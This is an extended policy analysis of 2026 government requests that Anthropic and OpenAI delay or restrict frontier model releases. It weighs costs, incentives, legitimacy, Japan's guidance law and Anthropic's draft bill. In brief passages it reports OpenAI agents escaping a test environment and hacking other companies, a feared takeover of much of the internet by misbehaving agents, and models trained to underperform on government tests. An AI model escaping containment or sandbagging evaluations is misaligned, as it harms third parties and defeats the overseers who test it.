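No public figure seems to exist for the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from its top model, but two clues suggest it is fairly low. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1来了！Anthropic再秀肌肉* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, it still advised customers to start most tasks on Opus 5, which cost half as much. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) notes that Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on models that the June order did not cover.

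The share of this revenue lost to a delay depends on how customers pay. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for the text its models process, with less from subscriptions. A subscriber will probably keep paying through a two-week delay. A programmer who pays by use may do the job with a rival's model instead, and won't repeat it when the new model arrives. Rivals are quick to encourage such switching. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours in early 2026, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

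Sometimes a delay costs almost nothing because the developer wasn't ready anyway. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the broad launch of GPT-5.6. The limited preview lasted 13 days. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have done this testing without the government's request.

Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, since a developer that sells less needs less computing power. But it can't save much on computers it has already committed to pay for.

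#### The stock market

A delay can cost a developer more by lowering its share price than by reducing its sales. In November 2026, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares to the public for $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each dollar off that price would have cost the company about $801 million, three times the middle estimate for a two-week delay.

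FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried to measure this effect in June. After the Fable 5 takedown, it left its central forecasts for Anthropic's revenue and stock market listing nearly unchanged. But it cut the chance of a listing by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent, and lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's value from $750 billion to $627 billion. It reversed most of these cuts once the government lifted the order, and Anthropic went public in November. Investors were presumably worried because they had discovered that officials could switch off the company's best product. Quietly agreeing to a short delay draws much less attention to that power.

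### Why a company agrees to a baseless request

A company that considers only its own interests will agree to a request when:

> cost of the delay < chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation + lost goodwill

The chance of retaliation here means the extra chance caused by refusing. Lost goodwill covers milder consequences, such as a slower review of the next model or officials who stop returning calls.

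Suppose a two-week delay costs $260 million, and retaliation would cost $5 billion, or roughly four weeks of Anthropic's revenue. Even if the company puts no value on goodwill, it should agree to the delay if refusing would raise the chance of retaliation by more than about 5 percentage points. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, few executives would estimate a smaller increase. Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). It also warned that measures like the June order could recur and do "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

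This calculation leaves out how dangerous the model is. An official with no evidence can get the same answer as one with proof of a safeguard bypass, as long as both can do the company the same damage. Compliance is therefore almost no evidence that a request had merit. For example, a company might agree to 95 percent of sound requests and 90 percent of baseless ones. If someone initially thought a request had a 50 percent chance of being sound, learning that the company agreed should raise that estimate to only about 51 percent.

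Real companies also care about safety, both for the public's sake and because an attack that used their model would bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so they have a further reason to accept a sound request. But if fear of retaliation is already enough to make a company comply, outsiders see the same behavior whether or not it also has safety reasons. OpenAI's explanation for limiting GPT-5.6 fits this pattern fairly well. It had safety reasons for a phased release, but it said it accepted the government's terms because they offered the "strongest path to broader availability".

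By this calculation, companies will resist long delays. If a delay costs $130 million a week, a company that expects refusal to cost it $500 million will prefer to refuse after about four weeks.

### When money favors release, and when it favors waiting

Competition is the most obvious pressure to release. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, described to Axios a "constant leapfrogging" between labs. If a new model keeps its lead for three months, a two-week delay uses up about 15 percent of the time the developer has to sell the best product on the market.

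A stock market listing usually adds to this pressure. OpenAI confidentially filed for one on June 8, less than three weeks before it limited access to GPT-5.6, and any visible slowdown in business sales would have raised questions about its growth. But by the end of the month, OpenAI was leaning toward delaying the listing until 2027 because of volatile markets, and the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models* suggests that government approval of each customer gave it another reason to wait.

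A delay can also suit a developer that is short of computing power. In a blog post it accidentally made public before announcing Mythos, Anthropic wrote that the model was "very expensive" to serve and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. So Anthropic had a commercial reason to restrict Mythos as well as a safety one. The safety reason may have been sincere, but outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

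Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. A developer short of computing power may earn very little on the extra customers a launch brings in.

A developer may also want to look responsible. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. By his account, Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A well-publicized delay might win some of that back through recruitment and sales. The delay also advertises the model, since people will assume that a model too dangerous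 to release must be very capable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his proposals for stricter rules would revive accusations that Anthropic uses frightening scenarios as marketing or wants to lock in its dominance.

#### How delays can protect large developers

The suspicion about dominance has some basis, whatever Anthropic intends. A company with $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit can wait a month and assign staff to work with government testers, but a startup that needs a launch to raise more money may not survive the wait.

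Large developers also know more about what officials want. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed its secret review framework to selected technology companies in August but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that the secrecy entrenches the biggest labs.

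A clear threshold would help. The law Anthropic has proposed would apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so most of its small rivals would be exempt. They have no such assurance under an informal system.

#### Who brings the complaint

The people who warn officials about a model can have financial interests too. Amazon, whose finding set off the June takedown, had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the takedown. But Amazon also sells competing models through its cloud service, and Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Roytburg that a setback for the leading lab does not hurt Amazon much. There is no good evidence that Amazon acted for commercial reasons. Officials should still have someone else reproduce a competitor's finding before they ask for a delay.

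### Asking one developer or all of them

A request to delay costs a developer much less if its rivals receive the same one. Suppose companies A and B are about to release similar models, and each can wait two weeks or release now. The table shows each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, relative to both releasing now, with A's figure first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | +100, +100 | −260, +200 |
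| A releases | +200, −260 | 0, 0 |

If A waits alone, it loses the $260 million from the middle estimate, and most of the customers it loses go to B. A's delay also does little for safety, because attackers can use B's model. If both wait, customers have no better model to switch to, so each company loses only $60 million in sales. Each also gains $160 million from a lower risk of a serious incident that would damage the whole industry, for a net gain of $100 million.

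Without outside pressure, each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both release and end up with nothing, although both would have gained $100 million by waiting. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made the same argument in a July petition for an international framework to slow AI development, according to Axios. When Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts.

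Now suppose officials ask only A to wait, and A expects a refusal to cost it $300 million in retaliation and lost goodwill. A waits and loses $260 million, B gains $200 million, and the public is hardly safer. If officials put the same pressure on both companies, both wait and both are better off. A developer that receives a request should therefore ask the officials whether its rivals have received one too, because asking the rivals could create the antitrust problem described earlier.

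In June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's best models were already under restriction, so the two closest rivals were both held back for a few days. The overlap was probably due more to luck than to planning.

Companies don't always follow the incentives in the table. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, though its rivals had not promised to do the same.

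### Foreign models and the competitiveness argument

A third developer that nobody has asked to wait can undo the benefit of a joint delay. If a foreign or open-weight model already gives attackers more than about 60 percent of the help that A's and B's models would, the $160 million safety gain from waiting falls below the $60 million in lost sales, and both companies would rather release.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised a broader version of this objection after the White House approached OpenAI. He wrote on X that Trump had been right to treat AI as a global race that the United States would win by being "pro-innovation", and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Two weeks earlier he had criticized Anthropic for not fixing or withdrawing Fable 5. The two positions are compatible if he opposes routine restrictions but accepts an exception for a specific flaw.

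The evidence on China's position is mixed. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models in cybersecurity. It also reported that the use of open-source Chinese models had surged on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers, as customers tried to cut their AI costs. But in November Amodei (quoted by StanislavKrym) put the American lead over Chinese models at up to 6 to 12 months. Both could be right, since American developers released much stronger hacking models in the meantime.

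A lead of that size can survive a two-week delay, but not many in a row. Lifland thinks making the most advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Chinese developers may face government restrictions too. Their government has discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delay* (2026).

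The usual reply to Sacks is that a serious incident would cost far more than a delay. Amodei (2026) gives a sense of the possible scale in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he was not answering Sacks. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If an incident would cost $200 billion and a two-week delay would cost everyone combined $1 billion, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of the incident by more than half a percentage point.

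That is a low bar, but a delay doesn't automatically meet it. Amodei based his worry on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked other companies. Delaying a public launch would not have prevented that, because the agents were never on sale. The reply to Sacks is much stronger when the danger comes from customers misusing a model and somebody uses the delay to make misuse harder.

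## Does agreeing give officials a power that no law gave them?

A delay can be worthwhile even if the officials who asked for it had no authority over releases. The two White House offices had no legal power to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's agreement didn't give them any. But if companies nearly always agree to such requests, a request works much like an order, without the limits that a statute would normally put on an order.

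### Who should decide who gets a dangerous model?

The main argument for deferring to officials is accountability. Voters can remove a government that handles a security threat badly, but not the head of Anthropic. After the White House objected to wider access to Mythos in April 2026, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that "private companies should not unilaterally decide how such capabilities are deployed." Companies also earn money from releasing a model, and they usually know less than the government about who might attack a power grid.

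Hashim defended a role for government, but not the one officials had improvised. In the same article, he complained that the White House had no concrete thresholds for blocking a deployment, and he added that Trump's supporters would be much less comfortable with this much discretion under a Democratic president. His argument also requires more accountability than there is when the public learns of a request only through leaks, as it did with GPT-5.6.

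Critics of the informal system say it is arbitrary. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has called government access through back channels "opaque and essentially lawless". In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) calls the June restrictions "vibe policymaking". He thinks a government that can't explain why it restricted Fable 5 but not weaker models with the same vulnerability will lose the trust of both companies and the public. He wants clear rules on "who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse."

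Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, has raised the more practical problem of a review backlog. Developers recently released six frontier models in three months. An early draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed 90 days for each review, so government testers could have had all six to review at once. The final order cut the period to 30 days, but a voluntary check could still cause a long delay if the testing center is short-staffed.

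A third position is that companies should accept mild oversight now because they will get something worse later if they don't. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, made this argument in late May, after Trump called off the signing of that early draft about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks had reportedly told him that some in the industry feared voluntary review would harden into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein, both legal scholars, concede that participating companies would ship later and that officials could favor some firms when choosing trusted partners. But they expect an AI-enabled cyberattack sooner or later, and without an agreed process the White House would respond with whatever it could put together under intense political pressure. They see a choice between rules that people can contest today and "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later.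 (Rozenshtein later joined Anthropic.)

Later events partly support them. Seventeen days after their article, the government forced two Anthropic models offline within hours, after only a reported safeguard bypass rather than a disaster. However, Trump had already signed the order, so having a voluntary process on paper didn't prevent the panic. Their argument also concerns accepting a known procedure, whereas a developer that agrees to a phone request with no stated standard is accepting the back-channel system that they and Ball were criticizing.

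### Authority, procedure and reasons

Some of this disagreement comes from treating legitimacy as a single test when it involves several. The first is whether the office has responsibility for the subject and the power to order what it is asking for. The second is whether its procedure is fair, which depends on whether the company gets written reasons, a known standard, a time limit and a chance to reply. The third is whether the reason for the request is good, which depends on whether waiting would make anyone safer. The requests in this table did well on some of these tests and badly on others.

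| Request | Authority | Procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish regulator to Meta, 2024 | Strong; it enforces EU data law | Fairly good, but it took 11 months | Reasonable; the law was unclear |
| Transportation officials to AT&T and Verizon, 2022 | Over aircraft, not over phone towers | A signed letter with a stated length, sent days before launch | Good; many altimeters had not been cleared |
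| White House offices to OpenAI on GPT-5.6, 2026 | To coordinate and advise, not to order | Poor at first; daily technical talks later | Fairly good; the model had strong hacking skills |
| Commerce to Anthropic on Fable 5, 2026 | Probably a statute, though its use was unprecedented | Very poor; no written details of the danger | Weak for the bypass, perhaps better for suspected Chinese access |
| National Cyber Director's office on British testing, 2026 | To ask, not to order | Poor; the public learned of it from the press | Weak |

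Commerce had the strongest legal tool of any American office in 2026, but its public case for the Fable 5 order was weak. The two offices that approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6 had almost no power over releases, but their concern about the model was more plausible. A developer that considered only legal authority would have taken the Fable 5 order more seriously than the GPT-5.6 request. That ranking is legally correct, but the request probably deserved more attention than the order on safety grounds.

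Fair procedure lets a developer check whether officials have a good reason for their request, though it doesn't guarantee that they do. Without written findings, the developer can't easily tell whether an official has proof or only a hunch. In some emergencies, writing everything down first would take too long, but that better justifies a late explanation than no explanation at all.

#### If the motive is political

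A model can be dangerous even if officials have a political motive for asking its developer to delay the release. The White House's 2012 advice against sending layoff notices was politically convenient and also legally correct. The motive still matters because it affects how much a developer should trust evidence that it can't see.

In the earlier example of a narrow bypass, a two-week withdrawal was worthwhile if there was more than about a 7 percent chance that the bypass was universal. Suppose the developer starts with an estimate of 5 percent. A neutral official would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if the bypass were universal and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. A warning from this official should raise the developer's estimate to about 17 percent, enough to justify withdrawal. An official who dislikes the company might be just as likely to warn of a universal bypass, but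 also raise the alarm 60 percent of the time when the bypass isn't universal. A warning from that official should raise the estimate only to between 6 and 7 percent, so the developer should leave the model up unless it gets to see the evidence.

Officials had reason to dislike Anthropic in June because the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. But companies have motives too. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Anthropic published its proposals for regulation during that lawsuit and while preparing to go public. Neither side's motives matter much if a third party can reproduce a finding.

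Some requests would be political. If an official asked a developer to delay a model's release until after an election because of its outputs about a candidate, the developer would have no safety reason to weigh, however polite and well documented the request was.

#### If two governments want opposite things

In the September dispute over early access for Britain's AI Security Institute, neither the British nor the US government had issued an order, but the US government could hurt the companies much more. A developer in this position will usually side with its home government, so its choice isn't evidence that the government is right. Britain seems to have had the better argument, though the extra access creates some risk of a leak.

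The conflict would be harder to resolve if one of the governments were acting under a statute, as the European Commission does with the AI Act. If US officials informally asked a developer to keep the same model from foreign governments, the developer would have a weak excuse for the Commission, because it could legally have refused the US request. Conner notes that the White House framework leaves open whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A developer might therefore discover such a conflict only after making a promise to one government.

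### Does one yes lead to more requests?

If a developer limits a launch after a single conversation, officials learn that they can influence a release just by asking. The next developer then finds it harder to refuse, because people will ask why it can't do what its rival did. Foreign governments may also reason that a company that waited for Washington can wait for them.

The cost of agreeing includes any further requests that agreeing encourages. In the middle estimate from the previous section, a two-week delay cost $260 million. If agreeing leads to an average of half an extra request of the same size, the total cost is $390 million. Nobody knows how many extra requests to expect, but a company that assumes none will agree too easily.

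In 2026, early agreements seem to have served as precedents for later government involvement. In the spring, Anthropic asked the administration to approve a list of organizations for Mythos. In June, OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes Google giving the government access before a release in July. In August, the administration completed a framework for a whole class of models, and in September it tried to decide which foreign testers could see those models.

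But the order of events doesn't show that each step caused the next. In July, Google may have been following its testing agreement with the Commerce Department, which AI Law Wiki (2026) dates to May 5, before either of the June restrictions. The draft of the executive order also existed in May, so the August framework was coming whatever OpenAI said. The models were also getting much better at hacking, which could have led to more requests even if every company had refused the earlier ones.

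When Anthropic showed reluctance on June 12, officials responded with an order. OpenAI may therefore have been reacting more to what happened when a company resisted than to any company's agreement.

Requests that spread to less capable models or come with weaker reasons would suggest that officials are relying on precedent rather than responding to growing danger. The September request about British testers fits this pattern, because officials gave weak reasons and asked for control over something new. There is also evidence against precedent. Meta and xAI released updated models in July, apparently without being asked to wait, and the September 22 launches by Anthropic and OpenAI showed no visible delay.

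Both June restrictions also ended within weeks, Anthropic's after 18 days and OpenAI's after 13. If each agreement had made officials bolder, one might expect the delays to get longer, but they didn't. This is probably the best evidence against the fear that a single agreement leads to permanent control. However, Bailey notes that the government never officially explained what triggered the restrictions or why it lifted them. The next developer can therefore cite two short delays but no rule that would keep its own delay short.

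There is fairly good evidence that officials now routinely ask developers to delay releases, but much less that they can keep a model off the market for long. No foreign government has clearly copied the American requests yet. Several US states have passed laws instead. In July, Illinois became the first state to require a third-party audit of AI models, which Bailey attributes partly to the lack of a coherent federal policy.

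### The August framework

The administration could have answered many of these objections by publishing its voluntary framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). More than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent representatives to the August 4 meeting at the White House. But a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

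Even those companies may not have a copy. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials didn't let attendees scan or photograph the document, so they have been working largely from memory. Leaks to reporters, including those in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), give a rough idea of the contents:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. One source summarized the definition as "you know what I mean".
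- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after release.
- Developers should preferably submit a model for the 30-day review when it is almost ready to launch.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan reads this as applying to the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework reaches internal use, which the June requests left alone.
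- Various officials take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- There is no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release.

The executive order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Hiding the exact test may be justified, since developers could train models to do badly on it and attackers could learn what worries the government. Those risks are a poor reason to hide who conducts the review, how long it takes or how a company can object.

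People who otherwise disagree about regulation have complained about the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public and said it "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Smaller developers, whose models are exempt from the review, told Nolan that customers might come to prefer models that appear to have the government's approval.

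It is also doubtful that the framework is fully voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a system of "soft compliance" in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions similarly says that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

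The framework remains unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed very little. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that congressional Democrats were still pressing for answers in October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director has since declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it reached with the nonprofit in September.

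A developer's main problem is that it can't hold officials to terms it doesn't have in writing. If a reviewer asks for a 45th day, the company may remember that the limit was 30, but it can cite only the executive order. It also can't tell whether a rival got easier terms.

### Japan's rules on asking

Japan has had a law on informal requests for more than thirty years. Its officials relied on them so heavily that the practice has its own name, administrative guidance. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), defines it as guidance, recommendations or advice by which an agency seeks "certain actions or inactions" from specified persons without issuing a binding decision. A request to delay a model would fit this definition well. The Act sets these rules:

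- Officials must stay within their agency's jurisdiction and remember that compliance depends solely on voluntary cooperation. They must not treat anyone worse for declining (Article 32).
- An agency that can't use its licensing powers, or doesn't intend to, must not force compliance by deliberately hinting that it could (Article 34).
- Officials must state the purpose and content of the request and who is responsible for it. If they mention a licensing power, they must also identify the law behind it, its requirements and why the case meets them (Article 35).
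- A company that gets an oral request can ask for it in writing, and officials must comply unless this would cause a "special hindrance" to their work (Article 35).
- When an agency plans to ask several companies for the same thing, it must publish guidelines first, with the same exception (Article 36).

If these rules had applied in Washington, Anthropic could have asked for a document after the 1 p.m. call on June 12. An official who brought up export controls would have had to explain why they applied. The administration would also have had to publish guidelines before asking several developers for early access, or say why it couldn't, which would have made it harder to keep the whole August framework secret.

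The Act has large gaps. An official could probably claim that writing down a cyber threat would hinder the agency's work. Exemptions include guidance whose direct purpose is to gather information and guidance that authorized officials give on the spot to protect public safety. A company can formally ask an agency to stop, but only if the guidance was meant to correct a violation of law and rests on a statute. OpenAI couldn't have used that provision, since releasing GPT-5.6 broke no law. The ban on punishing refusal is also hard to enforce, because an agency that is slow to approve a company's next application can usually give another reason for the delay.

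Still, the right to a written request seems valuable. Writing one takes a careful official perhaps an hour, and the right discourages requests that nobody would want to sign. The Act has a sensible rule for urgent binding decisions that would suit urgent requests too. An agency can act first, but it must give its reasons within a reasonable time afterward.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed limiting the government's power to block models by order. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come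 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would periodically examine companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the examination. To block the model, Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

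This would fix much of what went wrong in June. Officials would have to make a detailed case to a judge, and Anthropic could answer it. But the draft angered many of the people who usually side with the company:

- Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", objected that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.
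- Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that evaluators would need no license and expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a federal law that overrides state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. The draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.
- Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about its ability to enforce rules on everyone.

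Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But he thinks it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would put oversight in a civilian agency and require evaluators to have licenses. He also argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

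Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies", though its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In December Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

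Calvin's objection seems the strongest. A court that weighs only the harm of blocking a model will be biased toward leaving it on the market, and Congress could fix this by adding one sentence. The "imminent" requirement is also a problem for delays before release, because it is hard to show that an attack is imminent when nobody outside the company has the model yet.

None of the draft's provisions that critics have discussed would stop officials from informally asking a developer to delay a release. The draft might even encourage such requests, because Commerce officials who had to win a difficult court case would have the same reason to ask first as the FDA does. Developers could refuse more safely, since they would know what the government had to prove, but only if Commerce couldn't use export controls to get around the court. Japan's rules, by contrast, limit how officials make requests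 but give them no new way to stop a dangerous model when a company refuses. The United States currently has neither kind of law.

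## How should a developer decide and reply?

Without a law on how officials may ask for a delay, a developer has to set its own terms, preferably before the first request. Usually the best reply is to agree to wait a few days, ask for written reasons, and name a date on which the developer will release the model unless officials have shown by then why it shouldn't. Some requests deserve a refusal, though, and there are several possible replies between agreeing and refusing.

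### Six possible replies

| Reply | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | The developer's own tests confirm the danger, or it wasn't ready to launch anyway | Officials learn that asking is enough |
| Conditional compliance | The danger is plausible but unproven | Officials accept the delay and ignore the conditions |
| Counteroffer | A narrower measure would remove most of the danger | Officials treat the offer as a starting point |
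| Refusal with reasons | The claim fails testing, or officials give no reason that anyone can act on | Retaliation or a binding order |
| Request for a formal order | The developer doubts the request but could live with an order | The order is broader than the request |
| Court challenge | Officials have issued an order or punished the company | Courts are slow, and the company still needs the same officials |

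Conditional compliance means agreeing to a delay on stated terms, such as written reasons, a limited scope and an end date. OpenAI came fairly close to this with GPT-5.6 when it publicly called its preview a short-term step, but the government had not accepted an end date.

A counteroffer can include a staged release, stronger safeguards or closer monitoring. AT&T and Verizon got part of what they wanted this way in the 5G dispute. In its GPT-5.6 announcement, OpenAI describes measures a developer could offer, such as pausing a risky answer while a second model reviews it, or giving customers different levels of access.

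These offers take preparation. In June Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. A developer that can already switch off a single capability, or block access for one group of users, can offer much more at short notice.

A refusal helps only if the company can sustain it. Sarepta's refusal over Elevidys lasted a weekend and mostly showed officials that pressure works. Before refusing, a developer should decide what it will do if officials threaten export controls the next morning.

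Asking for a formal order can help the developer, because an order may excuse it from its contracts and makes an official responsible for the decision. But Anthropic's experience in June suggests that officials may write the order very broadly. A court challenge makes most sense after an order or an act of retaliation, since an informal request often ends before a judge can rule on it.

### A procedure for deciding

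A developer can choose among these replies in seven steps:

1. Identify who is asking and what authority they have. In June, AI companies were confused about which agency was directing AI regulation, according to a CNN story that the television station KEYT published. The developer should also ask who can end the delay, because Anthropic had to satisfy several agencies before its models came back.

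2. Ask for the reason, the scope and the end date in writing. The scope covers which model, which users and which step of the release. One paragraph is enough. If the official won't write it, the developer can email its own summary of the call and ask for corrections.

3. Grant a short automatic hold if the alleged harm is severe and irreversible. Three days seems about right, because engineers can usually check a safeguard bypass in that time. A crippled power grid would qualify, but embarrassing answers would not. Officials get one hold per claim, so they can't extend it by calling again. With a model already on sale, the developer may be able to suspend only the disputed capability. An automatic hold also lets engineers argue about the evidence without seeming to refuse, which was part of the trouble on June 12.

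4. Test the claim. Engineers try to reproduce the finding, repeat it on older and rival models, and estimate how much harm a delay would avert. OpenAI already has a process for reproducing, ranking and fixing newly reported bypasses. Somebody outside the team that built the safeguards should check the result.

5. Let named people decide who are not paid on launch targets. The group might consist of the head of safety, the chief lawyer and an outside director. Most employees of a developer own shares in it, so even this group has some interest in launching. It should first write down whether waiting would make people safer, and consider retaliation only afterward. Otherwise fear of officials can pass for a safety judgment.

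6. Record the request and disclose it. Someone should note the official's exact words right after the call, since courts consider wording and tone when they look for coercion. The public should learn which office asked, roughly why, and until when. OpenAI disclosed the government's request on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, but it did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied.

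7. Resume or renew on the set date. The developer releases the model unless officials bring new evidence or identify work that still needs doing. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days of early access, which seems a reasonable limit for all renewals combined. An official who wants longer should normally have to issue an order.

The developer's procedure would work better if the government had one too. Bailey proposes a "response ladder" that sets an action in advance for each level of severity. A developer could then see whether officials were asking for more than their own rules required.

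### Why ask for written reasons?

Giving signed reasons is easy for an official who has a test result to attach, and harder for one who has only a hunch or a political motive and would have to invent something. Whether the official gives reasons is therefore evidence about the request, even before anyone checks them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this evidence is worth. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has counted real requests. Suppose half of all requests are well founded. Officials give written reasons for 90 percent of the well-founded requests and 30 percent of the others. For a request that comes with reasons:

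> chance that it is well founded = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75%

Put another way, out of 200 requests, 100 are well founded, and 90 of these come with reasons. Of the 100 baseless requests, 30 also come with reasons. So 90 of the 120 requests with reasons are well founded.

Of the 80 requests without reasons, 10 (12.5 percent) are well founded, so one email moves the estimate from 50 percent to either 75 or 12.5 percent.

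Testing the reasons helps even more. Suppose that, among requests that come with reasons, engineers can reproduce the claim in 80 percent of the well-founded ones and 10 percent of the baseless ones. Reproducing the claim then raises the estimated probability that the request is well-founded from 75 to 96 percent, and failing to reproduce it lowers the estimate to 40 percent.

If developers didn't test the reasons officials gave, asking for them would probably become less useful over time. Officials who learned that any written explanation would secure a delay would write one for weak requests too. If they did so for 80 percent of baseless requests, receiving written reasons would raise the estimated chance that a request is well founded from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

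A low probability of harm doesn't always justify refusing a delay. A 12.5 percent chance of a catastrophe is worth a few days of checking, so the automatic hold in step 3 doesn't require written evidence.

### When the evidence is classified

An official may have a good reason that the law forbids them to share. In its proposal for federal AI rules, OpenAI argues that the government has security expertise and classified intelligence that no private company can replicate. If such secrecy were common, missing reasons would be weaker evidence against a request. For example, if officials could give reasons for only 60 percent of well-founded requests, a request without reasons would have a 36 percent chance of being well founded, up from 12.5 percent.

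Often only part of the evidence needs to stay secret. The government may need to hide how it learned of a bypass, but it can usually give the developer the prompts that trigger it. Engineers can test those without knowing where they came from.

If officials can't share even that much, an employee with a security clearance could read the evidence and tell the decision-makers only whether it concerns this model and whether waiting would help. But the government can revoke that employee's clearance.

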